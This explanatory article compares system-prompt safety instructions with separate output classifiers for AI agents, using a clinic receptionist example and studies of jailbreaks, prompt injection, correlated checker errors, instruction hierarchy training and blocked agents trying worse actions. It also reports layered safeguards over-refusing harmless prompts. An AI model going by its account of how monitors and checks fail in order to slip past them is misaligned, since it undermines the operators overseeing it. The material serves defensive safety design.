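# Separate output classifiers and safety instructions in the prompt: two ways of keeping an AI agent within its rules

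## How a safety instruction and a separate checker each work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a calendar, an email account or a payment system, so that it can carry out tasks as well as hold a conversation. Businesses use agents to answer phones and chats and handle routine office work, and nearly every business has things its agent must not do, such as promising a refund or diagnosing a rash. Businesses commonly enforce these rules in two ways. They can write the rule into the text the model receives before each conversation, or they can run a second program that checks the model's output and blocks a reply, or ends the conversation, when the reply breaks the rule. Many commercial products do both.

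The main model is the language model that holds the conversation or carries out the task, and the operator is the business that deploys it. To use a tool, the main model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software executes it. A tool call can move money or delete a file, so rules for an agent may have to cover its actions as well as its words.

### A rule in the system prompt

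A safety instruction is a prohibition in the system prompt, the operator's standing text that the main model reads before the user's messages. The system prompt can run to several pages, with prohibitions mixed in among details such as the agent's name and tone of voice, the opening hours and the steps for making a booking. Each time the agent has to reply, software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents or tool results into one sequence, with markers to show where each part begins, and passes it to the main model.

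The main model then produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that comes before, and the software picks one. If S is the system prompt, C the conversation and t₁ … tₙ the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(reply | S, C) = P(t₁ | S, C) × P(t₂ | S, C, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | S, C, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

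The safety instruction enters the calculation only as part of S. Adding "do not give medical advice" to S can make a reply that includes a dosage far less probable, but the reply is still possible, and no later step checks the finished text against the rule.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older security problem. In SQL injection, text that somebody types into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the typed text as a command. According to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), he sees enforcing a separation between data and instructions as the cure for such older bugs. A language model has no such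 separation to enforce, because inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

His subject was prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak, in which a user writes input designed to make a model break its rules. In both cases, the hostile text and the operator's safety instruction are part of the same sequence, and both influence the next token.

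Developers train their models to give the system prompt priority over other text in the sequence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "Chain of Command" that gives every instruction an authority level. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one with more authority, and neither the developer who builds a product nor the person who uses it can override OpenAI's hard rules. Following this ranking is a learned tendency, though, and OpenAI does not claim that its models always do it. One reason it gives is that training can never cover every possible situation. Another is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

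Small failure rates matter when businesses run agents at scale. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, limits each agent to 100,000 conversations a day by default, according to its technical reference *Get agent*. If an agent at that limit broke a rule in one of every 10,000 conversations (an invented rate), it would break the rule in ten conversations a day.

### Score, threshold, decision

A separate checker is any program other than the main model that inspects the model's input, output or proposed actions and can intervene. An output classifier is a separate checker that labels the main model's output as allowed or not allowed. Typically, it gives a piece of text x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that a violation is more likely. The classifier intervenes if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the operator or developer has chosen in advance, and otherwise lets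 the text through.

Such a program can fail in two ways. A miss is a violation that it lets through, and a false block is permitted output that it stops. The rates of the two errors are

miss rate = P(s(x) < τ | x breaks the rule)

false-block rate = P(s(x) ≥ τ | x is permitted)

Lowering the threshold τ reduces misses but adds false blocks. No choice of τ eliminates both unless every violation scores higher than every harmless text, which hardly ever happens with real language.

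The rarer violations are, the larger the share of a classifier's blocks that are mistakes. Suppose a clinic's agent writes 10,000 replies a week, 20 of which break its rules by giving medical advice, and the classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly stops 1% of other replies. It will stop 18 bad replies and about 100 good ones, so roughly 85% of its blocks will be mistakes. The same pattern holds for any check on a rare event.

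Some checkers don't use a score. AG2, a software framework for building multi-agent systems, lets developers write checks as text patterns. In one example from AG2's *Guardrails*, any reply containing "password", "account number" or a string that looks like a card number goes to a compliance agent. The check is fast and gives the same result every time, but it would also flag a reply that told a customer how to reset a password. AG2 recommends patterns for things with a known format and language models for anything that depends on context. If a developer uses both, it recommends running the pattern first.

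### Three kinds of checker

The first kind of checker is a model trained to classify text. Its developers collect and label examples of permitted and forbidden text, then adjust the model's numerical weights until its scores agree with the labels. The rule is not written out anywhere in the finished model, so changing it requires new examples and more training. The texts it classifies in use may also differ from its training examples. This is called distribution shift, and it can make the classifier's scores badly wrong. The Constitutional Classifiers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are this kind of checker.

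A checker can also be a small general-purpose language model given a written rule. The operator writes a rule such as "block any reply that recommends a treatment", and the small model reads it together with the main model's reply and returns a verdict. Nobody has to collect examples, and the operator can change the rule by editing the text. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents, ElevenCreative and ElevenAPI* records that when the company introduced checks of this type in February 2026, the rule could be up to 10,000 characters long and the operator chose between two small Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to apply it.

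A probe does not read text at all. While the main model works through a sequence, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. A probe takes one of these lists, h, and typically computes something as simple as

s = σ(w·h + b)

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. Since the main model has to compute h in any case, the extra cost is tiny. The drawback is access. A business that rents its main model over the internet normally sees only the text that comes back, so probes are mostly an option for the companies that run the models themselves.

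Instructing and checking are less distinct when the checker is a small model with a written rule. That checker also follows a prompt, by the same next-token process as the main model, and it can also get the rule wrong. The two models can even come from the same family, as they would have if an operator had kept the default main model in ElevenLabs' reference, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and picked Flash-Lite as the checker.

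The two methods differ in which model reads the rule, what else that model reads, and who can address it. For the main model, the prohibition is one line among many, and the model also has to be helpful, book the appointment and keep track of an hour of conversation. The checker only has to decide whether one rule has been broken. A user can talk to the main model directly for as long as he likes, trying one wording after another. His words reach an output checker only through what the main model writes, or as background if the operator passes the conversation along. These differences are the basis for the argument that a separate check depends less on the agent's own obedience.

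However, a checker that reads only the agent's reply can miss violations that depend on the question. If a caller asks whether she may double her tablets tonight and the agent answers, "Yes, that should be fine," the reply alone has no medical content, so the checker has nothing to flag. A checker that also sees the question can easily catch the problem, but the caller then controls part of the text it reads.

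### One reply from a healthcare receptionist

ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*, its documentation for operators, includes the example of a healthcare receptionist that must not give medical advice. The company uses "guardrail" for several quite different mechanisms, and following a single reply through the system shows how they differ.

Suppose a patient phones a clinic to move an appointment and then asks how much ibuprofen she can take for her back. Before the call, the clinic wrote a safety instruction into the system prompt. ElevenLabs advises operators to put their most important rules under a heading named "Guardrails", because it says models are tuned to give that heading extra attention. The software transcribes the patient's question, adds it to the sequence after the system prompt and passes everything to the main model. At this point, an input checker called the Manipulation Guardrail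 can end the call if the patient's words look like an attempt to override the agent's instructions, but an honest question about ibuprofen should not trigger it.

The main model now drafts its reply. Most of the time, it probably follows the safety instruction and offers an appointment with a doctor. Suppose that this time the draft names a dose instead.

The clinic has also set up a Custom Guardrail, the small general model with a written rule. For healthcare, ElevenLabs suggests rules against diagnosing conditions and recommending specific treatments or dosages. The small model receives the draft, compares it with the rule and returns "block" or "allow". ElevenLabs says the model evaluates the agent's responses but does not specify whether it also receives the patient's question, so the case of the doubled tablets remains unresolved. The clinic could add a pre-built Content Guardrail. The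 reference page lists seven categories, including medical and legal information, each with an adjustable threshold that defaults to 0.3. According to ElevenLabs' release notes, the log of a triggered guardrail stores either "the judge's rationale or the classifier verdict", which suggests that the product contains both written-rule checkers and trained classifiers.

In this case the verdict is "block". The execution mode setting determines whether the system holds the reply until the verdict arrives, and therefore what the patient hears.

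| | Streaming mode (the default) | Blocking mode |
|---|---|---|
| What can reach the user before the verdict | On a call, a little audio, often under 500 ms; in a text chat, part or all of the reply | Nothing |
| Added delay | None | Typically 200–500 ms |
| What can follow a block | The call ends | The call ends, or the agent retries up to three times |
| Recommended for | Voice agents | Text agents |

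On the telephone, half a second of speech is a word or two, so the patient would probably not hear the dose. In a text chat in streaming mode, the whole reply may be on the screen before the verdict arrives, in which case the check ends the conversation after the harm has happened. ElevenLabs advertises independent evaluation of every reply "without adding latency", which is true only of streaming mode. Google Cloud leaves the same trade-off to operators. They decide whether its audio-quality supervisor, a second agent that monitors a live call, holds back the active agent's response until it has finished its assessment or lets the response proceed in the meantime.

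The clinic's receptionist is a voice agent. If the clinic keeps the recommended mode, a block always ends the call. The patient gets no explanation, though the clinic can find one in its logs. She can call back immediately because the system does not ban her, but there is no automated appeal.

Ending the call on a single block also means that even a low rate of false blocks per reply can cut off many harmless calls. If a checker wrongly stops 1% of harmless replies and a harmless call contains 20 replies, the call has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of finishing, so almost one in five would end early. At a false-block rate of 0.1%, about 2% would. This calculation assumes that errors on different replies are independent, which is doubtful, since a checker is likely to make repeated mistakes on the same sort of topic. The share of harmless calls cut off could be higher at a clinic that mostly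 discusses medicines and lower at one that mostly books appointments.

In March 2026, ElevenLabs added a retry option to Custom Guardrails, which at first could only end the conversation. In blocking mode, the system deletes the offending draft, inserts a message telling the main model that a guardrail blocked its reply, and has it write a new one. The default message also instructs the model to apologise and ask whether the user would like to know something else. The checker then examines the new draft. If the checker still rejects the reply after up to three retries, the call ends. Each retry requires another generation and another check, and ElevenLabs warns that blocking mode, especially with retries, can behave less predictably on voice calls.

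The message that triggers a retry is itself an instruction to the main model, so the retry depends on the model following instructions just after it has failed to do so, although the checker also checks the new response. An operator can write a better message than the default. For the clinic, the obvious choice is to tell the agent to transfer the patient to a person, and ElevenLabs supplies a template for this. The main model still has to call the transfer tool, which the operator must have enabled beforehand. In AG2's framework, the handover does not depend on the main model. When a check fires, the software itself passes control to another agent that the developer has named, and the conversation continues.

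ElevenLabs calls system prompt hardening, its term for writing clear rules into the system prompt and reinforcing them, "the foundation" and says it keeps the agent on track in the vast majority of interactions. It calls the independent check "a safety net" for whatever gets past the prompt. For the most critical rules, the company advises operators to state the rule in both places. ElevenLabs' *Guardrails 2.0*, which announced the current design, explains that agents can drift in long conversations, users find creative ways to push them, and well-defined policies do not always hold. These reasons are plausible, but they explain the design without showing that it works, since ElevenLabs is selling the product and neither the announcement nor the documentation gives a measured failure rate for either layer.

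The Focus Guardrail adds instructions to the system prompt, although its name can suggest a check on the agent's replies. ElevenLabs classes it as system prompt hardening, which its product page describes as hardening the prompt "with additional instructions", and says it reinforces the operator's instructions throughout the conversation. An operator who switches on only Focus therefore adds text to the main model's prompt, but no second program checks the output. The technical reference shows the guardrails as off by default, so turning on Focus is all it takes to create this configuration.

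### When the main model ends the conversation itself

Termination means ending a call, chat or run when a checker fires, rather than blocking a single reply or asking for a new one. A user whose conversation is closed cannot tell whether a checker closed it, because some main models can also end conversations.

The best-known case dates from August 2025, when Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end chats in its consumer products. Anthropic explained in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that the feature came mainly from its exploratory work on model welfare, which asks whether an AI system might have interests that deserve protection. The company said it was highly uncertain about its models' moral status and regarded letting them leave abusive conversations as a precaution with little downside. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had tended to end harmful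 conversations when testers let it. Anthropic also said the feature has some relevance to safeguards.

Claude was to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed, or when the user asked it to. It was not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user could not send more messages in the closed chat but could immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Because users could continue in these ways, the feature was probably not meant to keep forbidden material from them.

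Here the main model itself produces the signal to stop, guided by its training and by Anthropic's directions, whereas a checker is a second program that scores the conversation against a threshold. If the main model doesn't produce the signal, the chat goes on. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that when a reporter tried to provoke the model, it "just kept chatting and refused to hang up". One informal attempt proves little, and a feature reserved for extreme cases ought to be hard to trigger, but the example illustrates that ending a chat this way depends on the main model, as following a safety instruction does.

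Voice agents have both mechanisms under the same name. ElevenLabs' reference lists "end_call" as a tool that the main model can use when it judges a conversation to be over and as the default action when a guardrail fires, so the receptionist's patient hears the line go dead in both cases.

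## Theory: why a separate check should help, and what that assumes

Companies that sell voice-agent software often argue for a separate checker on the grounds that the main model has too much else to do. According to LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails*, a rule about watching for threats "competes with the agent's primary job" of holding a natural conversation, so a second model should do the detecting. Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

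1. A safety instruction fails when the main model disobeys it. A persistent user may have talked it round, a long conversation may have crowded the rule out, or the situation may be unlike anything in its training.
2. A separate checker need not share the cause of that disobedience. It has one rule to apply and no caller to satisfy, and it may never see the words that led the main model astray.
3. So the main model and the checker fail together less often than the main model fails alone.

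The conclusion is close to trivial, because two programs can never both fail more often than either one does. An operator needs to know how much less often they both fail, which depends on how many causes of failure they share.

The argument also assumes that the checker's verdict takes effect without the main model's help. LiveKit's design does not meet this condition. When its second model detects a problem in the caller's words, software adds a message to the agent's context, and the agent is supposed to act on it in its next turn. This may well improve detection, since the background model can be slower and more capable than the one talking to the caller. But a main model that doesn't follow its system prompt can also fail to follow this message. If ordinary software ended the call instead, the check would not depend on the main model following instructions.

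### How often both fail

Take the calls in which a patient asks the clinic's agent something that tempts it to break its rule, such as how much ibuprofen to take. Let p be the share of these calls in which the main model gives forbidden advice, and q the share in which the checker would let such advice through. The share in which both fail, so that the patient hears the dose, is

P = pq + r·√(p(1−p)·q(1−q))

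where r is the correlation between the two failures. If r is 0, a failure by the main model gives no clue about whether the checker will fail too, and the joint rate is simply the product pq. If r is positive, they tend to fail on the same calls. The formula is exact for any two yes-or-no events. Their covariance is P − pq, and r is by definition that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)).

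Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the same formula to stacks of safeguards. They point out that multiplying the failure rates, which is the usual reasoning behind stacking, assumes that r is 0. With invented rates of p = 5% and q = 10%, the assumption matters a great deal:

| Correlation r | Both fail | Share of the main model's violations that pass the checker |
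|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 75% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 100% |

At r = 0.3, a checker that misses 10% of violations in general misses about half of those this main model commits. A vendor who tests a checker on a library of forbidden texts measures something like q, which may poorly predict the figures in the right-hand column. At r = 0.69, the highest value these two failure rates permit, the checker misses every violation the main model commits, so a check can be worthless even when the correlation is well below 1.

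A check is still worth having when the correlation is moderate. At r = 0.3, it halves the rate of violations that reach the patient, from 5% to 2.5%. Multiplying the two rates would give a tenfold reduction, to 0.5%.

An operator who knows p and q but not r can conclude only that the joint rate is between 0 and 5%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper on checks for tool-using agents, gives similar limits for any number of checkers that can each block on their own. The combined false-block rate is between the highest individual rate and the sum of all the rates. Adding a checker can reduce misses but cannot reduce false blocks.

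### Why two models make the same mistakes

Two models trained on much the same text are likely to share some gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of transliterated Telugu, an Indian language. If the input classifier cannot parse it, the output classifier cannot either, so multiplying their miss rates from English tests gives the wrong combined miss rate for a deployment in India. The extreme case is a main model that checks its own replies.

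Shared context can also raise r. A checker that reads the whole conversation also reads whatever misled the main model. Ray added one short misleading passage to the text that 11 AI judges were assessing. At a fixed threshold, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of them. The sample had only 35 violations, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance. The clinic runs the same risk if its checker reads the patient's question along with the reply.

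Several groups have measured how often language models err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. These figures are not values of r, because they leave out how often both models are wrong.

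Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, does measure r. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

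With nine models (k = 9) and a correlation of r = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Using a checker from a different company helps less than one would hope. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had correlations of about 0.44 and models from different families 0.39. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar pattern when newer models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right more than 90% of the time. The correlation between their errors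 was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a dataset about safety, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

A difference in capability seems to help more. When Hossain and colleagues paired a frontier model with a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the average correlation was only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, at 66%, but they may still be useful as checkers. With p still at 5%, a hypothetical checker that misses 10% of violations with r = 0.56 would leave both layers failing in 4.2% of cases, while one that misses 30% with r = 0.07 would leave both failing in 2.2%. The weaker checker gives better protection in this example, although it might also stop more harmless replies, which the calculation does not include.

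Findings about panels that vote do not carry over directly to a checker that can block on its own. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote overrules a model that is alone in being right. A system that blocks whenever any checker flags an action would act on a correct flag from only one checker, but also on every false alarm from only one checker.

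All of these studies ask two models to answer the same question, whereas a main model writes the reply and its checker judges it. A main model may be able to recognise a dosage as medical advice and still give one because the caller kept pressing. For failures of that kind, correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 are probably too high. But if the main model has misunderstood the rule, a similar checker is likely to misunderstand it too, and the measured values may be about right.

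Alotaibi and Ahmed come closest to measuring this pair of safeguards. They ran an automated attacker against Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, protected by either a safety system prompt or a separate guard model. The attacker succeeded on 75% of attempts against the prompt and 3% against the guard model. Across the harmful requests it tried, the correlation between the two sets of successes was 0.058. With success rates this far apart, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.10, so the low figure is weak evidence that prompts and checkers fail on different requests.

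For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the average correlation was 0.585. Most of this arose because some requests get through easily whichever safeguard is used. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the correlation dropped to 0.171. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a better-protected model, request difficulty explained only about a third of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues made a similar adjustment for their frontier judges, using the small models' errors to measure difficulty, and the correlation on their main dataset hardly changed. It is therefore still unclear how much an operator can gain by choosing a more unusual checker.

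### What termination costs

The earlier estimate of how many harmless calls the clinic's checker would cut off comes from a general formula. For a false-block rate f per reply and n replies,

share of harmless conversations ended = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With illustrative values of f = 0.5% and n = 20, the formula predicts that false blocks end about 9.5% of conversations. It assumes independent errors, which is close to the worst case for a given average rate, because the share can never exceed 20 × 0.5% = 10%. If false blocks cluster, fewer conversations end, but the harm falls repeatedly on the same people. For example, if all false blocks occur in the tenth of calls that concern medicines, the rate per reply in those calls is 5%. The checker would then cut off only 6.4% of calls overall, which improves the clinic's average, but it would cut off about 64% of the calls about medicines, making the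 line nearly useless to anyone asking about a prescription.

The other cost comes from the rarity of violations. If v is the share of replies that break the rule and d the share of violations that the checker detects, then

share of alarms that are correct = vd / (vd + (1 − v)f)

Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is a violation, the checker detects 90% of violations, and the false-block rate is again 0.5%. Out of 1,000 replies, the checker will block 0.9 violations and 5 harmless replies on average, so only about 15% of the replies it blocks are violations. To raise that share to half, the developer would have to cut the false-block rate to about 0.09% while still detecting 90% of violations.

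A better safety instruction lowers this percentage further. If the clinic rewrote its system prompt and violations fell to 1 in 10,000 replies, under 2% of alarms would be correct, even though patients would be safer and the checker would be just as good. So the share of correct alarms is a poor measure of a check's value, which depends on how the harm of a missed violation compares with the harm of a call cut short. A clinic might reasonably accept six wrongly ended calls for every correct one to catch a dangerous dose, but almost certainly not to enforce a rule against discussing competitors' prices.

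### Rules that a check can enforce exactly

A check for a rule like "no medical advice" needs a threshold and will make some errors, but some rules can be checked perfectly. A perfect check never lets a violation through and never interferes with an agent that is keeping to the rule. Ray works out which rules allow this for an assistant that can send email and transfer money, where the check inspects each action before it happens and the action cannot be undone.

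For a separate check to enforce a rule, every violation must become definite at a particular action, and the check must be able to tell from the record so far whether the next action is that one. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions, because the check can keep a running total for each recipient and refuse any transfer that would exceed the cap. The rule "Send nothing after the user has revoked access" also meets them.

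The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" cannot be checked one action at a time. A missing confirmation might still arrive, so no single action ever shows that the agent has broken the rule. The check has to allow or refuse the payment before anyone can tell whether a confirmation will follow, so it may allow a payment that is never confirmed or stop an agent that was about to comply.

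The theorem assumes that the check gets correct answers to every factual question in the rule, and that refusing an action has no side effects. Enforcing the cap takes only arithmetic and a reliable clock. Ray's third example, a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, also requires deciding what counts as personal information, and a model that makes this decision will sometimes be wrong. An operator can therefore use ordinary software to enforce "Never refund more than £50 per customer per day" perfectly, but enforcing "do not be too generous with refunds" will always depend on a model's judgement.

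Two proofs limit what checks on text can do. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a language model can produce any string of text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it breaks the rule. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, if a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists, for any language model there is a second model, harmful under some definition of harm, whose outputs no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's.

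Neither result helps an operator much in choosing between an instruction and a checker. Both are consistent with a checker that misses one violation in a billion, and Amer and colleagues state that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error rate. They also show that a list of forbidden actions can be enforced exactly if a monitor observes every action and can stop it. Like Ray's theorem, this supports checking what the agent does over judging the text that leads up to it.

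### The best possible trade-off

For rules that need judgement, lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks. Ray shows that no checker with a given set of information can improve this trade-off beyond a certain limit.

Suppose the checker sees only the agent's reply. For each possible reply, one could in principle calculate the ratio of its frequency among violations to its frequency among permitted replies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a checker that blocked the replies with the highest ratios first would have the lowest possible false-block rate for any given miss rate. Running the checker three times, adding a second model that reads the same reply, or wrapping both in hand-written rules cannot do better, because the lemma covers every way of making a decision from the reply alone.

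For example, the reply "Yes, that should be fine" might answer a patient's question about doubling a dose or about arriving ten minutes late. A checker that sees only the reply can't tell the two cases apart, so it can only block both, pass both or choose at random. Combining fifty such checkers wouldn't help. They would need more information, in this case the patient's question.

This result describes an ideal checker, and real checkers fall short of it. In practice, a second model that reads the same text can still help by bringing a mediocre system closer to that ideal. The result also assumes a single decision whose circumstances do not depend on the checker, which is often untrue for agents.

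Ray also describes a way to guarantee that the chance of missing a violation anywhere in a run is at most δ. The developer collects labelled violations and sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate at each step is at most δ/H, where H is the number of steps in the run. The guarantee requires the violations in use to resemble the labelled ones, which an attacker tries to prevent. It can also require many labelled violations. To guarantee 5% over 20 steps, the expected miss rate at each step has to stay within 0.25%. Because the method counts the next, unseen violation as a possible miss, this takes at least 399 labelled violations, even for a checker that catches every one of them.

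In Ray's own test of 23 AI judges, with a target of 5% for a single step, the method set every judge's threshold so low that it blocked everything. No judge could have passed, because the calibration set was too small. It held 18 of the test set's 35 violations, and with 18 examples, the one unseen violation alone counts for 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which is already above the target. At a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

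### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray proves that evaluating a planned checker from recordings of the agent working without it can give the wrong answer, even with unlimited recordings. In this method, evaluators score the recordings and calculate what the checker would have stopped.

The proof compares two imaginary agents, each of which takes two actions. With the check switched off, both behave identically, sometimes committing a violation in their first action but never in their second. With the check switched on, one responds to a block by carrying on harmlessly, while the other may attempt a new violation. Recordings made without the check contain no blocks, so a tester cannot use them to tell the two agents apart or to determine how much blocking is needed to keep each one safe. The proof assumes that the tester cannot rule out either kind of agent beforehand. A tester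 who already knew how an agent reacts to being blocked could still use the recordings.

The right threshold depends on this reaction too. Let x be the probability that a proposed action is a violation, λ the cost of letting a violation through, and w the cost of blocking a permitted action. If a block has no effect on later actions, the checker should block when λx ≥ w(1 − x), which is the same as x ≥ w/(λ + w). If a missed violation is nine times as costly as a false block, it should block at a probability of 10% or more. When blocks do affect what follows, Ray's rule becomes

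block if λx − w(1 − x) ≥ Γ

where Γ is the expected later cost after a block minus the expected later cost after letting the action through. An agent that responds to blocks by trying something worse has a positive Γ, and the checker should then intervene less readily than the simple calculation suggests.

Ending the run removes part of this problem, because a stopped agent cannot propose anything else, but retries bring it back. Suppose the clinic's main model writes a forbidden dose every time and the checker misses 10% of such drafts, independently. If the first block ends the call, the patient hears a dose 10% of the time. With the three retries that ElevenLabs allows, the checker may have to catch four drafts in a row, and the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A real main model will often correct itself after a block, which is why retries are offered, but the operator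 has to test whether it does with the checker running. A caller who phones back after a termination gets the same extra chances.

Ray tested a small agent with and without a check on each action, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents encounter prompt injections. Over 949 runs, a check built on a 3-billion-parameter model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of all tool calls. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check and 5 succeeded only with it. For a lighter check built on a 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding numbers were 29 and 22, a difference that chance could explain.

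Some attacks succeeded only when the check was in place, which Ray takes as proof that blocking changes an agent's behaviour. But ordinary variation between runs may explain some of them. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran identical prompts with random sampling turned off, 6.3% of the responses still differed.

Their study has firmer evidence that testing safeguards separately does not predict how they perform together. They combined six safeguards, leaving out the strong guard model, and attacked the system. Based on the results for each safeguard, they would have expected attacks to succeed on 47% of harmful requests, but 57% succeeded. The error was larger for harmless requests. With all seven safeguards in place, the system refused 83% of a set of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, compared with the 60% expected from the separate tests. The refusals included 23 prompts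 that no single safeguard had refused.

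## Experiments on safety instructions alone

The simplest way to test a safety instruction is to send the same requests to the same model with and without it and count the violations. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. Their "self-reminder" was a short note before the user's message and another after it, both telling the model to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content. They combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with 10 harmful requests and ran all 580 combinations five times on each of four models.

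| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The reminder helped Vicuna least, whose developers had put little emphasis on safety in training. Xie and colleagues think a reminder can only activate values the model has already learned in training. If so, reminders should work well for general rules against harmful content, but it is less clear that they would work for a clinic's ban on medical advice, since general-purpose models normally answer health questions.

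The 67% figure overstates how well a typical jailbreak worked, because the researchers kept only those that had succeeded against undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. The people who wrote those jailbreaks also hadn't seen the reminder. When Xie and colleagues wrote two attacks aimed at the reminder, it remained mostly effective. But a more elaborate attack, meant to extract people's email addresses, succeeded 80% of the time with the reminder, down from 93% without it. The reminder had little effect on most of 12 standard language tasks, though accuracy on one fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. It also made ChatGPT write more about its own responsibility.

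### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) changed the model itself instead of adding a reminder. They argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the system prompt. Their method is the origin of the ranking that OpenAI now calls the Chain of Command.

The training data included both instructions that agree and instructions that conflict. For the first kind, a language model wrote a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into parts and spread them over the system prompt and the user's message. The model in training learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second kind, a language model wrote system prompts with rules such as "never give legal advice", along with user messages meant to trick a model into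 breaking them. The model in training learned to answer as if the conflicting message did not exist, or to refuse if that left nothing sensible to say. The examples of agreement are necessary because a model that sees only conflicts could learn to ignore users altogether.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had similar training without the hierarchy examples. Protection of the system prompt's contents improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also made some extra refusals, mostly of harmless requests that looked like attacks. Writing the ranking into the system prompt without any training worked far less well, although adding it to the trained model's prompt sometimes gave a small further improvement.

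Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer OpenAI method and define the ranking exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting down from the most trusted. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose a clinic's system prompt forbids the agent from naming a dose, and a patient asks for one. No reply can satisfy both, so the agent should follow the clinic's rule. If she asks for an answer in Spanish, the agent should answer in Spanish, because it can do so without breaking the rule.

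The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. Each task contains a rule that a short program can check, such as "output must be valid JSON" or "never reveal this PIN". An attacker model gets several tries at writing a user message that makes the current model break the rule. The model in training then answers the best attack several times, and the program scores the answers. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder messages. OpenAI left out rules that need judgement, such as "no medical advice", because a model acting as judge can be fooled. Any improvement on those rules therefore has to carry over from training on much simpler ones.

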